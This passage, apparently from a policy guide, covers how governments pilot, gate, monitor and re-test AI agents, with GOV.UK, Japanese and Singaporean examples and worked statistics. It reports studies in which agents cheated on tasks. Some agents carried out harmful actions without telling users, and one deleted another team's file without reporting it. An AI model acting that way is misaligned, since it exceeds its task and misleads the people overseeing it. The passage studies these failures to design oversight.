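The best documented British example is GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot the Government Digital Service built for the government's website. It answers questions from published guidance and takes no action for the user, so its trials are weak evidence about agents. They are still a good record of how a government opened an AI system to the public over almost three years.

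The first experiment, in 2023, had five phases of about two weeks each, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The first three were internal and included red teaming, in which colleagues tried to break the system. A dozen users then tested it, and after good results the team invited 1,000.

A larger pilot began on the website in November 2024. The team linked to it from selected business pages, as the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes, and ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reported a plan for up to 15,000 users. A pilot in the GOV.UK app followed in 2025. According to the government's public record of the tool, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the team would limit this pilot to 2,000 users and four weeks, then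 remove access. Removing access at a set time is a good rule for any pilot, because someone then has to decide to reopen the tool.

The table combines these accounts with results from the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| Trial | Setting and size | Accuracy | Attempted misuse | Unanswered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 2023 | Private trial; a dozen users, then 1,000 invited | Below the level GOV.UK needs; no rate given | Red teaming found some exploits beforehand; no count for the trial | Some, for example when a page was too long; no rate given |
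| Web pilot, from November 2024 | Business pages; 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions | No separate figure | 508 attempts across the web and app pilots, all blocked | Some, when the wording was unclear; no rate given |
| App pilot, 2025 | Test version of the app for iPhones; 641 users asked 2,670 questions | No separate figure | Included in the 508 | 12% of in-scope questions, in the figure published in March 2026 |

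Accuracy rose from 76 per cent at the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent in the latest figure, which covers all topics. The assessors were strict and often marked an answer inaccurate because it covered only part of the question. A partial answer can still mislead someone, for instance by leaving out an income limit. A chatbot can also look more accurate by declining hard questions, so the accuracy figure needs to be read with the answer rate. If both figures describe the same mix of questions, about 79 out of 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer.

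Users' ratings changed much less than accuracy did. In 2023, nearly 70 per cent of 157 survey respondents found the answers useful and just under 65 per cent were satisfied. In the app pilot, the figures were 73 and 64 per cent, but only 45 people responded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 73 per cent figure is roughly 59 to 84 per cent, so we can't tell from the surveys whether users liked the newer version more.

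Some real users also overestimated the chatbot's accuracy because they trusted GOV.UK, a problem that internal testers would have missed. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that after the team rewrote its warnings, just under 80 per cent of participants in later research understood that answers could be wrong. That is an improvement, although the researchers had changed the question, and about one participant in five still didn't understand. A benefits office should expect people to trust an agent too much for the same reason, with worse results if they confirm forms without reading them.

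Users can create pressure to loosen safeguards too. They waited an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer, and satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. The team could show the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of its safety checks.

In May 2026, the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) announced that the team was opening the chatbot more widely, starting with all users of the app. The team planned to test ways of adding it across the website later that year.

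### The jobseeker assistant

A second British project is closer to an agent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) chose Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, starting with employment. Anthropic calls it an agentic system that guides people through government processes as well as answering their questions. It is designed to give career advice, help people find training, explain what support is available, and refer people to the right service for their circumstances.

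The assistant is also meant to remember earlier conversations, so that jobseekers don't have to start again each time. Users can control what it remembers and can opt out. Memory adds a risk that GOV.UK Chat's trials did not test. Someone who mentions depression in March may not want that to affect the assistant's suggestions in June. Before inviting real jobseekers, testers should check that deleting a memory removes it everywhere, including from any summary the assistant has made.

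Anthropic's engineers are to work alongside civil servants and developers at the Government Digital Service so that the government can eventually maintain the system on its own. That independence matters at each stage as well as at the end of the contract, because officials who need the supplier to explain every fault can't judge for themselves whether to let in more users. Anthropic's announcement gives no date for the handover. A stage gate could test officials' independence by having them find a planted fault, fix it and release the new version without help.

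The project follows DSIT's "Scan, Pilot, Scale" framework, which Anthropic describes as a phased approach that lets both sides test and learn before a wider roll-out. The announcement doesn't say how many people will take part or what result would justify scaling. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service wrote that it was still experimenting with agents that get things done for users, and in May its engineering account again described agentic AI as an experiment. Neither post gives results or a launch date for the jobseeker assistant.

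### Japan's Gennai platform

Japan's Digital Agency (デジタル庁) first gave Gennai, an AI platform it had built for government work, to its own staff in May 2025. Over three months, about 950 of its 1,200 staff used the platform more than 65,000 times (デジタル庁, 2025). On 29 May 2026, the agency opened Gennai to about 100,000 officials across government, with a plan to reach about 180,000, according to its *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for "Government AI GENAI"*.

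Before they had agents, the officials had a chatbot and applications for specific tasks, such as searching past answers to parliament. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI* lists the announcement of two agent tools, Agent Chat and GENAI Workbench, on 20 October 2026, along with a safety standard. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* that ministries began to get Agent Chat in turn that day and that the Workbench was due by about December. The 180,000 officials are therefore the intended users, and many of them did not yet have an agent in October.

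Agent Chat can read files, search the web and carry out several steps to produce a document. The Workbench is a personal environment for building software that can open any website, run commands and chain together tens or hundreds of steps. The agency lets officials use Agent Chat after they accept a pop-up warning. To use the Workbench, they must show a certain level of knowledge, for example in a literacy check, and get an administrator's approval. Stricter entry makes sense for the more powerful tool, but a literacy check does not test the agent itself.

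The safety standard divides duties among users, administrators in each ministry and the Digital Agency's developers. The agency wrote it with help from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Its main rules, as 春夏冬 describes them, include these:

- Officials must not copy AI output into official documents without checking it.
- Before an agent edits important files, they should back the files up and limit which ones it can change.
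- Workbench users must not run a process they don't understand, and must stop and report anything abnormal.
- If a use is likely to be high-risk, officials set out its purpose, risks and safeguards and report it to their ministry's chief AI officer.
- Developers keep development, staging and live systems separate, need approval to change the live system, and keep audit records that nobody can alter.

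These rules are sensible but demanding for users. An official who can check a two-page summary against its sources will struggle to check 200 steps of file changes and web visits, especially if she isn't a programmer. The rules that developers enforce in software are likely to be more reliable. The provisions 春夏冬 reports also concern people's duties and access, and include no error rate at which the agency would pause the roll-out.

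The agency also arranged closer support for 34 officials from 27 organisations, selected for a workshop on 17 November to build prototype agents for problems in their own work with about 20 advisers from 11 AI companies, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (2026). In a group this small, advisers can see where each person gets stuck, which would be impossible with 180,000 people. Ideally, such a workshop would come before a tool's wide release, but this one came four weeks after Agent Chat began to roll out. It could still produce useful test cases for the Workbench.

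### Writing a stage gate

A stage gate needs a measure, a threshold, a sample, a decision-maker and a consequence for failure. The Government Digital Service had measures for GOV.UK Chat. Its six criteria covered whether answers stuck to GOV.UK content and were relevant, accurate and complete, and whether the chatbot performed consistently and avoided inappropriate output. Each new version had to aim to improve at least one criterion without making the others worse. That is a good rule for developers, but successive versions can meet it and still not be good enough for the public.

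The benefits office could use the following gate when deciding whether to move from staff to invited applicants. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Threshold | Sample | If the result misses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a wrong income figure, before officers correct them | At most 3 | 400 drafts, over two months | Stay with staff, fix the cause and take one new sample |
| Another family's data in a draft or message | None | 3,000 sandbox runs and every staff draft | Stop the agent that day and investigate |
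| Officers' time per form, including checking | Median of 35 minutes or less | 100 forms with the agent and 100 without, assigned at random | Stay with staff for a month, then stop if there is no improvement |
| Planted errors that officers catch | At least 18 | 20 errors in invented applications | Improve the checking screen and repeat with new errors |

The first threshold is stricter than it looks because it has to allow for a sample that contains few errors by luck. Suppose the office wants fewer than 2 per cent of drafts to contain a wrong income figure. If it finds two such drafts in a sample of 100, the true rate could still be about 6 per cent. If it finds no more than three in a sample of 400, it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 2 per cent.

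This caution means that an agent with a true error rate of 1 per cent, half the permitted level, would fail the gate 57 per cent of the time. With 1,000 drafts, the office could allow 12 errors and the same agent would pass about four times in five, but collecting the sample would take five months instead of two. The parties should choose the sample size before they start, because afterwards each will prefer the one that gives the result it wants.

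One named person should decide whether to widen the pilot. At the benefits office, this could be the head of casework, who will have to deal with the families if the agent fails. The project manager is a poor choice because a decision to wait would delay his own project. The company keeps its right to stop the agent, but it shouldn't be able to widen the pilot on its own. The decision-maker should write down her reasons, particularly if she departs from the gate's criteria.

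### How many clean runs are enough

For the gravest failures, the threshold is usually zero. But how much does a run of successes prove? Let *p* be the chance that the agent fails on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

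(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The last column below shows how long the benefits office would take to collect the runs from its 200 real applications a month.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Errors this allows in 100,000 cases | Time at 200 applications a month |
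|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 | Less than a week |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | Six weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 15 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 12 and a half years |

The limit is the highest failure rate the office can't rule out, not an estimate of how often the agent fails. After 300 clean runs, the limit is 1 per cent, though the true rate may be zero. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the cases the agent will handle later, which is never quite true.

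GOV.UK Chat's safeguards blocked all 508 known attempts at misuse, but the same calculation still gives an upper limit of about 0.6 per cent on the success rate, or six in every 1,000 attempts. Even that limit is optimistic, because attackers learn from one another and the count would omit a successful attempt that nobody noticed. The team describes such attacks as a continuing risk and accepts in its public record that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

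The table also shows why the benefits office can't rely on a pilot alone to prevent its worst outcomes. To show that the agent sends a family's payment to a thief in fewer than one case in 100,000, the office would need about 300,000 runs without that error, or 125 years of applications. Sandbox runs are faster, but they leave out whatever the testers didn't think of. Protecting payments with the restricted login in the risk register takes far less effort, and the office can then use its limited sample to check for errors that software can't block, such as choosing the wrong income figure.

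### How gates fail

The most common way to weaken a gate is to choose the threshold after seeing the results. When the Government Digital Service opened GOV.UK Chat more widely, it cited the 90 per cent accuracy figure among the reasons for its confidence. That may well be good enough for a chatbot that links to its sources, but the team's accounts of the pilots don't give a minimum score set in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether 85 per cent would have delayed the launch. The team did show restraint earlier by continuing to test with limited groups for more than two years after it said, in January 2024, that accuracy fell short of what GOV.UK needed.

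A team can also keep a threshold but repeat the test until the agent passes. An agent with a true error rate of 2 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of passing the benefits office's first test by luck. If the office takes five samples without improving the agent, the agent has about a 19 per cent chance of passing at least once. The gate therefore allows only one new sample after a fix. If the agent fails again, the decision-maker should consider whether it suits the task at all.

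A launch date set in advance can commit an agency to expanding a pilot before the results are in. In December 2025, Japan's prime minister instructed that more than 100,000 officials should be able to use Gennai from the following May, according to デジタル庁's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026). The agency opened it to about that number on 29 May. Nothing suggests that it skipped a check to do so, and its own staff had by then used the platform for a year. But an agency in that position would find it very hard to report that the system wasn't ready. Ministers can reduce the pressure by announcing the date of a decision instead of the date of a launch. "We will decide in May whether to extend the trial" still gives the team a deadline, but lets the agency hold back if the results are bad.

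Other gates fail because they compare the agent only with its own earlier versions. After GOV.UK Chat's first trial, two readers of the team's blog asked how it compared with searching or browsing the website. The team replied that it had made no direct comparison because its existing measures of search weren't suitable. It made one in the web pilot, where 99 people carried out timed tasks. According to its public record, the chatbot was faster and easier to use than browsing alone, and "comparable to using GOV.UK Search". This result is less encouraging than a survey in which most people call the chatbot useful, but it is more helpful to someone deciding whether to pay for it.

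Gennai has a built-in comparison for new models, in which officials see different models' answers in random order, without the models' names, and choose the one they prefer, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. Hiding the names stops people from favouring a famous product. But people may prefer a fluent answer to a correct one, so the method works best for judging style and clarity. For applications like Mrs Lim's, the office should grade the agent's forms and the forms officers complete without it against the same answer sheet.

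## Monitoring the agent and deciding when to stop

Once real applicants use the agent, the benefits office has to notice failures early enough to limit the harm. That requires a usable record of every run, officers with time to read some of those records, and written rules on when to stop.

### What to record

An officer should be able to reconstruct a run months later without relying on the agent's own account of it. For Mrs Lim's application, the record would include:

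- her request, the documents she uploaded, and the versions of the model and its instructions
- every page and file the agent opened, and when
- every tool it called and everything it typed or sent
- the permissions it used, including attempts that the software blocked
- each approval, with who gave it, what that person saw on the screen and how long they took
- the outcome, and any later correction, complaint or appeal

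Complaints are the easiest item to lose because they usually arrive in a different system from the one that records the agent's runs. If both systems use the same application number, an officer can trace a complaint made in May to a run in March.

The list of pages matters because an agent may read something important and not mention it. *SEAM* (2026) describes tests in which a fact on the screen made the requested action harmful. Agents often reached the page with that fact and went ahead anyway. In the worst of three sets of runs, they carried out the harmful action and told the user nothing 76.7 per cent of the time. When the fact was in an extra email outside their path, they almost never opened it. A reviewer needs to tell these cases apart because an agent that missed a page needs different instructions from one that read it and carried on.

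The record is a privacy risk, since one screenshot can show Mrs Lim's income and her mother's illness. The office can reduce the risk by keeping two records. An event log would list times, tools, page addresses, field names and approvals, but not what the fields contained. Software should remove search terms from the page addresses, since they could also reveal the illness. A separate, restricted store would hold the screenshots and documents.

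Officers who review a case need both records. The company needs the event log without names, plus masked screenshots of the failures it has to fix. Managers on both sides can work from counts and short summaries. The store should also record who opened each file, because staff may look at files out of curiosity.

IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete the records of problematic runs, which seems to conflict with data minimisation. The office can satisfy both by deleting the screenshots of ordinary runs once the time for an appeal has passed and locking those of suspect runs until the case is closed. The seven-day limit in the risk register is long enough for the company's copy but too short for the office's, because Mrs Lim may not see a wrong payment for a month.

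### Which actions need approval first

The team chose controls for the risk register using a rule from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. Higher-risk actions must be approved beforehand, while lower-risk actions can be reviewed afterwards if they are reversible and leave people a means of redress. The table applies this rule to three more actions the agent might take for the benefits office.

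| Action | Can the office undo it? | Does Mrs Lim have redress? | When a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort her documents into payslips, tenancy papers and letters | Yes, in seconds | Yes, because officers can still see the originals | Afterwards, in a sample |
| Email her to ask for a missing payslip | No, but a second email can correct most mistakes | Yes, she can reply or phone | Before sending, unless the wording is fixed and the address is already on file |
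| Close her application as incomplete | Yes, an officer can reopen it | Only if she finds out in time | Before closing |

The exception for emails is looser than IMDA's advice, which counts sending a communication as irreversible. The exception seems reasonable for a standard reminder, but not for a message the agent writes itself. Closing the application looks reversible in the office's database, but Mrs Lim could lose a month's money before she learns she needs to complain.

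An approval is useful only if the person giving it can judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that a prompt without context, such as "Allow this action?", leaves users essentially guessing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone and letting users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. A good prompt at the benefits office might read: "Close this application? The agent found no payslip, but one uploaded file was unreadable. The applicant would lose March's payment."

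Even a clear prompt can omit information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie elsewhere in the run. Suppose an officer lets the agent read the hospital letter, and later lets it send the landlord a summary of the household. Both requests look ordinary, but approving both could reveal the mother's dementia to the landlord. The second prompt should therefore show the full summary and list the documents it draws on.

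If no officer is available to answer, the agent should wait. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable or when the agent tries something that no approval policy covers.

### How often a sample finds a failure

Post-hoc review usually means reading a sample. Suppose the service has grown to 500 runs a day and officers review 5 per cent of them, chosen at random. The agent fails seriously in 0.2 per cent of runs, and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the failures they are shown. The number of failures they find each day is:

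500 × 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.04

Reviewers therefore find one failure every 25 days on average. The agent fails about once a day, so they miss about 24 failures for each one they find. The wait between finds also varies a lot. There is a 37 per cent chance that reviewers will find nothing in a given 25 days, and a manager could easily take that as good news.

Automatic flags can direct reviewers to the runs most likely to have failed. Simple rules can flag an attempt to open a forbidden page, repeated calls to the same tool, or an income figure that doesn't match the payslip. IMDA also suggests software that detects unusual trajectories, and agents that monitor other agents. Suppose these checks flag 70 per cent of failed runs and 2 per cent of good ones. Reviewers would then have about 11 flagged runs to read each day, and could use the rest of their 25 daily reviews for a random sample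 of the unflagged runs.

| Method | Reviews a day | Average time between failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 25 | 25 days |
| Random 20% | 100 | 6 days |
| Every run | 500 | 30 hours |
| Flagged runs, plus a random sample of the rest | 25 | Less than 2 days |

At ten minutes per review, 25 reviews take about four hours, while reading all 500 runs would occupy 11 officers full time. Flags are clearly the better use of reviewers' time, but only about one flagged run in 15 is a real failure, so reviewers may start to dismiss flags without looking properly. The random sample is also smaller than it would be without flags, so reviewers would find a failure that the flags can't detect only about once every 143 days instead of every 83. The office should never give up the random sample altogether, because it is the main way to learn what the flags miss.

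### A joint monitoring group

Someone has to review these results regularly and judge whether the pilot should continue. In clinical trials, a data and safety monitoring board does this while the trial is still running. According to King & Spalding's *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees*, the American drug regulator considers the board's main responsibility to be recommending whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* stresses that members must be independent of the sponsor and the investigators. Ideally, only the board sees interim results that show which patients received which treatment. The board only advises, and the sponsor and investigators remain responsible.

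The benefits office and the company could set up a group of six: a caseworker, a security specialist and a data protection officer from the office, two engineers from the company, and an outside chair, perhaps from a welfare charity. Every week they would all receive the same figures on failures, flags, rejected actions and complaints. They would advise the head of casework, who would make the decisions. Duty staff on either side could still stop the agent without consulting the group.

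The group should write down its grounds for stopping before the first real user arrives. A useful example is the trial of iron supplements for Gambian children described in *Haem iron versus ferrous iron salts to treat iron deficiency anaemia*. Its board can raise the alarm if participants are in danger, or if the safety data are too poor to tell. For an agent, the equivalent of poor safety data is a gap in the logs. The office should stop the agent when one appears, even if nobody has reported harm.

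Trials differ in how much they leave to judgement. In *Assessing the comparative effectiveness of Tai Chi versus physical therapy*, a trial for people with knee osteoarthritis, the board decides whether to stop based on the data and on rules set in advance. The board in *Prevention of persistent pain with lidocaine infusions in breast cancer surgery (PLAN)* meets after every 400 patients and has no specific stopping boundaries. An agent pilot needs fixed rules for the most serious failures, but judgement works better for patterns that nobody predicted, such as a series of unusual complaints from one community centre.

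#### Where the comparison breaks down

Trial boards are far too slow for an agent. The board in *Suvorexant for alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder* meets at least once every four months, and the agent would complete about 60,000 runs in four months. Trials have faster channels for emergencies. In *The PrEPARE Pretoria Project*, an HIV prevention trial, staff report serious events to the lead investigators within 24 hours and to the board within 72. But the agent would still complete 1,500 runs in 72 hours, so software or a duty officer has to stop it first, and the group can discuss the event afterwards.

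A joint group isn't independent either, since five of its six members work for the parties. The FDA, the American drug regulator, recognised in an earlier guidance document that government sponsors can have different conflicts of interest from those of industry sponsors. The outside chair can't outvote the other five, but she should have the right to publish her disagreement.

Hiding interim results is also less practical than in a clinical trial. Trials do it so that early, unreliable figures don't influence the people running the study, but the staff running an agent have to see its failures to fix them. The office could still wait until the stage gate to tell the project's sponsors how the agent's error rate compares with the officers'. Finally, a drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas suppliers update agents and attackers learn how to trick them.

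### When to pause

The rules below use the severity ratings from the risk register. The numbers are invented.

| Level | Example | What triggers a pause | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A misspelt street name that Mrs Lim corrects | Nothing automatic; the group looks at the weekly total | Nothing |
| Serious | A wrong income figure that could leave her in debt | Seven in a week's random sample of 125 forms | The agent's work on income |
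| Grave | A family's address reaches a stranger | One case, confirmed or reasonably suspected | The whole agent |
| Unknown | Missing logs | More than 1% of a day's runs | The whole agent, until recording works |

A near miss should get the same severity rating as the harm it would have caused if the last control had failed. Not every near miss needs to trigger a pause, but the group should hear about each one the week it happens.

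If reviewers normally find a wrong income figure on 2 per cent of forms, they will reach the threshold of seven by chance in about 1.3 per cent of weeks, which means a 29 per cent chance of at least one unnecessary pause over six months. If the rate rises to 6 per cent, the chance of a pause in the first week is 63 per cent. A lower threshold would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms. A few false alarms are acceptable because each one only means that officers enter incomes by hand for a day or two.

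During a pause, officers finish open applications themselves and extend any deadline that someone would miss because of the pause. The duty officer also alerts the company under the agreement's notification terms. Governments want companies to be just as prompt. *S'pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026) reports that Singapore and other countries asked major AI companies for full and immediate transparency in October 2026.

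### Putting errors right

When a reviewer finds one serious failure in a random sample, the office should assume there are others. Officers can search the event log for every run with the same form field, page or model version, then check those cases by hand. They should do this before the company's fix goes live, because the fix won't help the families already affected.

The office should tell those families even if it has already corrected the record. Mrs Lim's letter should explain in plain words what went wrong, how it affects her money, what the office has done and whom she can phone. She shouldn't have to apply again or prove that the agent made the mistake. If the agent has revealed her address to a violent former partner, an officer should phone her that day because a letter is too slow.

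Correcting the form is often not enough, because another department may have copied the wrong income and a school may have used it to refuse free meals. An officer should trace the figure everywhere it went and confirm that each copy is right. If the agent caused an overpayment, the office should consider writing it off, because Mrs Lim has probably spent the money and had little chance of spotting the error.

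### Can people keep up?

The main objection is that agents work too fast for people to supervise them. According to an opinion article on Singapore Law Watch, an employee may genuinely review ten AI decisions a day, but at 10,000 the human is in the loop "only on paper". Staff cuts make the problem worse. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

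Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. Those who set standing rules in advance blocked fewer, mostly because they chose "ask me" as the rule and then said yes when the agent asked.

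In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a single correct task came in between. The last figure comes from just six people, but it suggests that seeing a failure doesn't keep reviewers alert for long.

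The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers rejected it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic check. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, so people doing real work may be more careful, although Anthropic's real users approve 97 per cent of prompts.

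These results suggest that the 80 per cent catch rate in the sampling example is optimistic. The average time between failures found rises from 25 days to 51 if reviewers catch 39 per cent of failures, and to 147 if they catch 13.6 per cent. None of the studies tested caseworkers reading payslips. Expertise seems to help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, though both groups were small. The office can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by planting errors, then use that figure in the formula.

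#### Asking people less often

The best way to meet this objection is to save people's attention for the decisions that need it. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that its agent proposes but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are evidently reading it. An officer could approve the agent's plan for Mrs Lim's application once, then review further requests only if the agent needs to depart from the plan or take a high-risk action. According to IMDA, Singapore's GovTech has also reduced the burden on approvers by letting its developers run coding agents in sandboxes where some commands need no approval.

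Software can block many actions outright. Thian reports in *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* that agents in GovTech's pilot of the AI Assistant Desk cannot delete files or email outsiders, and can write to only a limited number of people at once. When an action is plainly outside the task, blocking it is safer than asking a person to approve it. In another part of Yan's experiment, an automatic check referred all seven excessive actions to participants, who approved 46 per cent of them.

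Automatic checks are also improving. Anthropic's check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, far more than people did, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Rojas would let an agent run without a person only if it had minimal privileges and the agency had a strong risk management framework and continuously monitored its networks. Those safeguards may be enough for routine IT work, but they are not enough for benefits work, because network monitoring won't detect that the agent has entered take-home pay where the form asks for gross pay. An office with too few officers to check such figures should give the agent fewer cases.

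#### Checking the reviewers

Managers can also check whether review is still working. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate may just mean the agent is good, but it is a warning if reviewers also miss planted errors. Review time is more informative than reviewers' confidence. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The office could limit each officer to perhaps 20 reviews per session and rotate the work.

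#### Singapore's agent registry

It also has to be clear who should monitor each agent. In November 2026, AsiaOne reported that GovTech was still developing a registry to record who owns each agent and what it does. The government may eventually consider a nationwide registry.

With a registry, a duty officer who sees an alert at night can find the right person to call, and a security team that discovers a faulty tool can look up every agent that uses it. The registry can also reveal agents whose owners have changed jobs. But someone can be listed as the owner of 30 agents and check none of them, so agencies should also record when the owner last reviewed each agent's logs, who covers when the owner is away, and how to switch the agent off. If the last review was too long ago, the software can suspend the agent until the owner reviews its logs.

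## Repeating the checks when the system changes

By the time the benefits office has enough runs to pass a stage gate, it may be running a different system from the one it started testing. The company may have replaced the model, or a web team may have redesigned the form. IMDA warns that small changes to a complex agent system can cascade into larger effects. The office therefore has to find out about each change and decide which earlier checks to repeat.

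### What can change, and who changes it

| What changes | Who makes the change | How the office finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company | Advance notice, and the version number in each run's log |
| The company's safety service | The company, or both parties if they loosen it | Advance notice |
| The agent's instructions | Usually the office | Its own change log |
| Tools, including extra agents | Either party | Its own change log, or notice from the company |
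| Permissions | The office | Its own change log |
| The office's form and guidance | The office, though often another team | A program that compares the pages each night |
| Other websites the agent uses | Neither | The same nightly comparison |
| Users | Neither, although the office decides whom to invite | Weekly figures on languages, types of case and unfinished forms |
| Attackers' methods | Neither | Warnings from the company and security agencies, and blocked attempts in the logs |

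The office can easily miss changes it makes itself. A web editor who rewords the form's question about rent may never have heard of the pilot, so each new version of the form should also need the pilot team's approval before it goes live.

One change can also affect several services at once. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) points out that many of an organisation's agents may share one model, and therefore its weaknesses. If the housing and benefits offices use the same model, each has to test an update on its own work, because a model that handles tenancy letters well may still make mistakes with income figures.

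Sometimes a political decision forces a change of model. After a presidential directive of 27 February 2026, the US State Department replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in StateChat, a chatbot for its own staff, according to Defense One (2026). The department asked staff who had built their own tools on Claude to move them by 6 March, a week after the directive. The new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than the old one's. At a benefits office, a model with older training data might use an out-of-date income limit, so testers would need to check that the agent takes such figures from the current guidance.

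### How much to repeat

Cressman's playbook for American state and local agencies covers change types and review paths as part of governing an agent. Matching each change type to a review path in advance makes sense, because a team that has just finished an update will want to believe that the update needs no review.

IMDA offers some categories to start from. A technical change, a change in the agent's surroundings, a drop in performance or a new legal requirement might prompt a review. Minor changes, such as refining a prompt, may get a lighter review. A new model or more autonomy may require a full review, and a critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

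The author's scheme below adapts these ideas to the benefits office.

| Review | Changes that usually need it | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Note it | A correction to a page the agent never opens | Records the date and who made the change |
| Run regression tests | Reworded instructions, a redesigned form, tighter permissions, an update to the safety service | Repeats its saved tests in the sandbox before the change goes live |
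| Reopen the risk register | Wider permissions, a new group of applicants, a new kind of attack, a change in benefit law | Rates the affected rows again, adds tests for them, and runs the regression tests |
| Go back a stage | A new model, extra agents, a tool that can send or change something | Does all of the above, then returns to the previous stage until the agent passes its gate again |

The scheme is stricter about instructions than IMDA's. Telling the agent to "be thorough" could undo an earlier instruction to leave out personal details that the form doesn't need. Regression tests would probably reveal this within a day.

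Going back a stage does not have to interrupt the service. If invited applicants are already using the agent, the old version can keep serving them while officers try the new one on drafts.

Several small changes can add up to a large one, so the office should run the full set of regression tests every three months even if no single change required it. Either party should be able to raise the level of review, but both should have to agree to lower it. The office can install an urgent security fix before testing it, because delay could be more dangerous than the change, and limit the agent to saving drafts until the tests are complete.

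Singapore's GovTech has introduced new tools in a similar way. According to IMDA, in October 2025 GovTech gave coding agents only to its own developers, for use on low-risk systems, and blocked connections through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to outside tools. By May 2026, after red teaming its new safeguards, GovTech was starting to allow approved connections, first for its own developers and later for other agencies.

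### Why a new model needs its own record

Suppose the agent has completed 3,000 runs without revealing one family's data to another. If the company then installs a new model, those runs no longer show how often the agent will fail, because models from the same company can behave very differently.

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Agents cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8 per cent with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one test, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. An agent at the benefits office might similarly mark a question about a missing payslip as answered to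 finish the form.

Neon and Flash belong to different generations, so this is an extreme comparison. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in the same generation as Neon, had a rate of 18.6 per cent. An upgrade can also reduce cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, although the confidence interval for the newer model runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

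A model that does well on one measure may do badly on another. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. Changing supplier could therefore reduce one risk in the register and increase another.

The office can reuse its invented applicants and answer sheets, and the restricted login will still block changes to Mrs Lim's bank account, though testers should confirm this. The office has to measure error rates again. It also has to remeasure the share of planted errors that officers catch, because officers have learned to look for the old model's mistakes and the new one may make different ones.

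### Adding more agents

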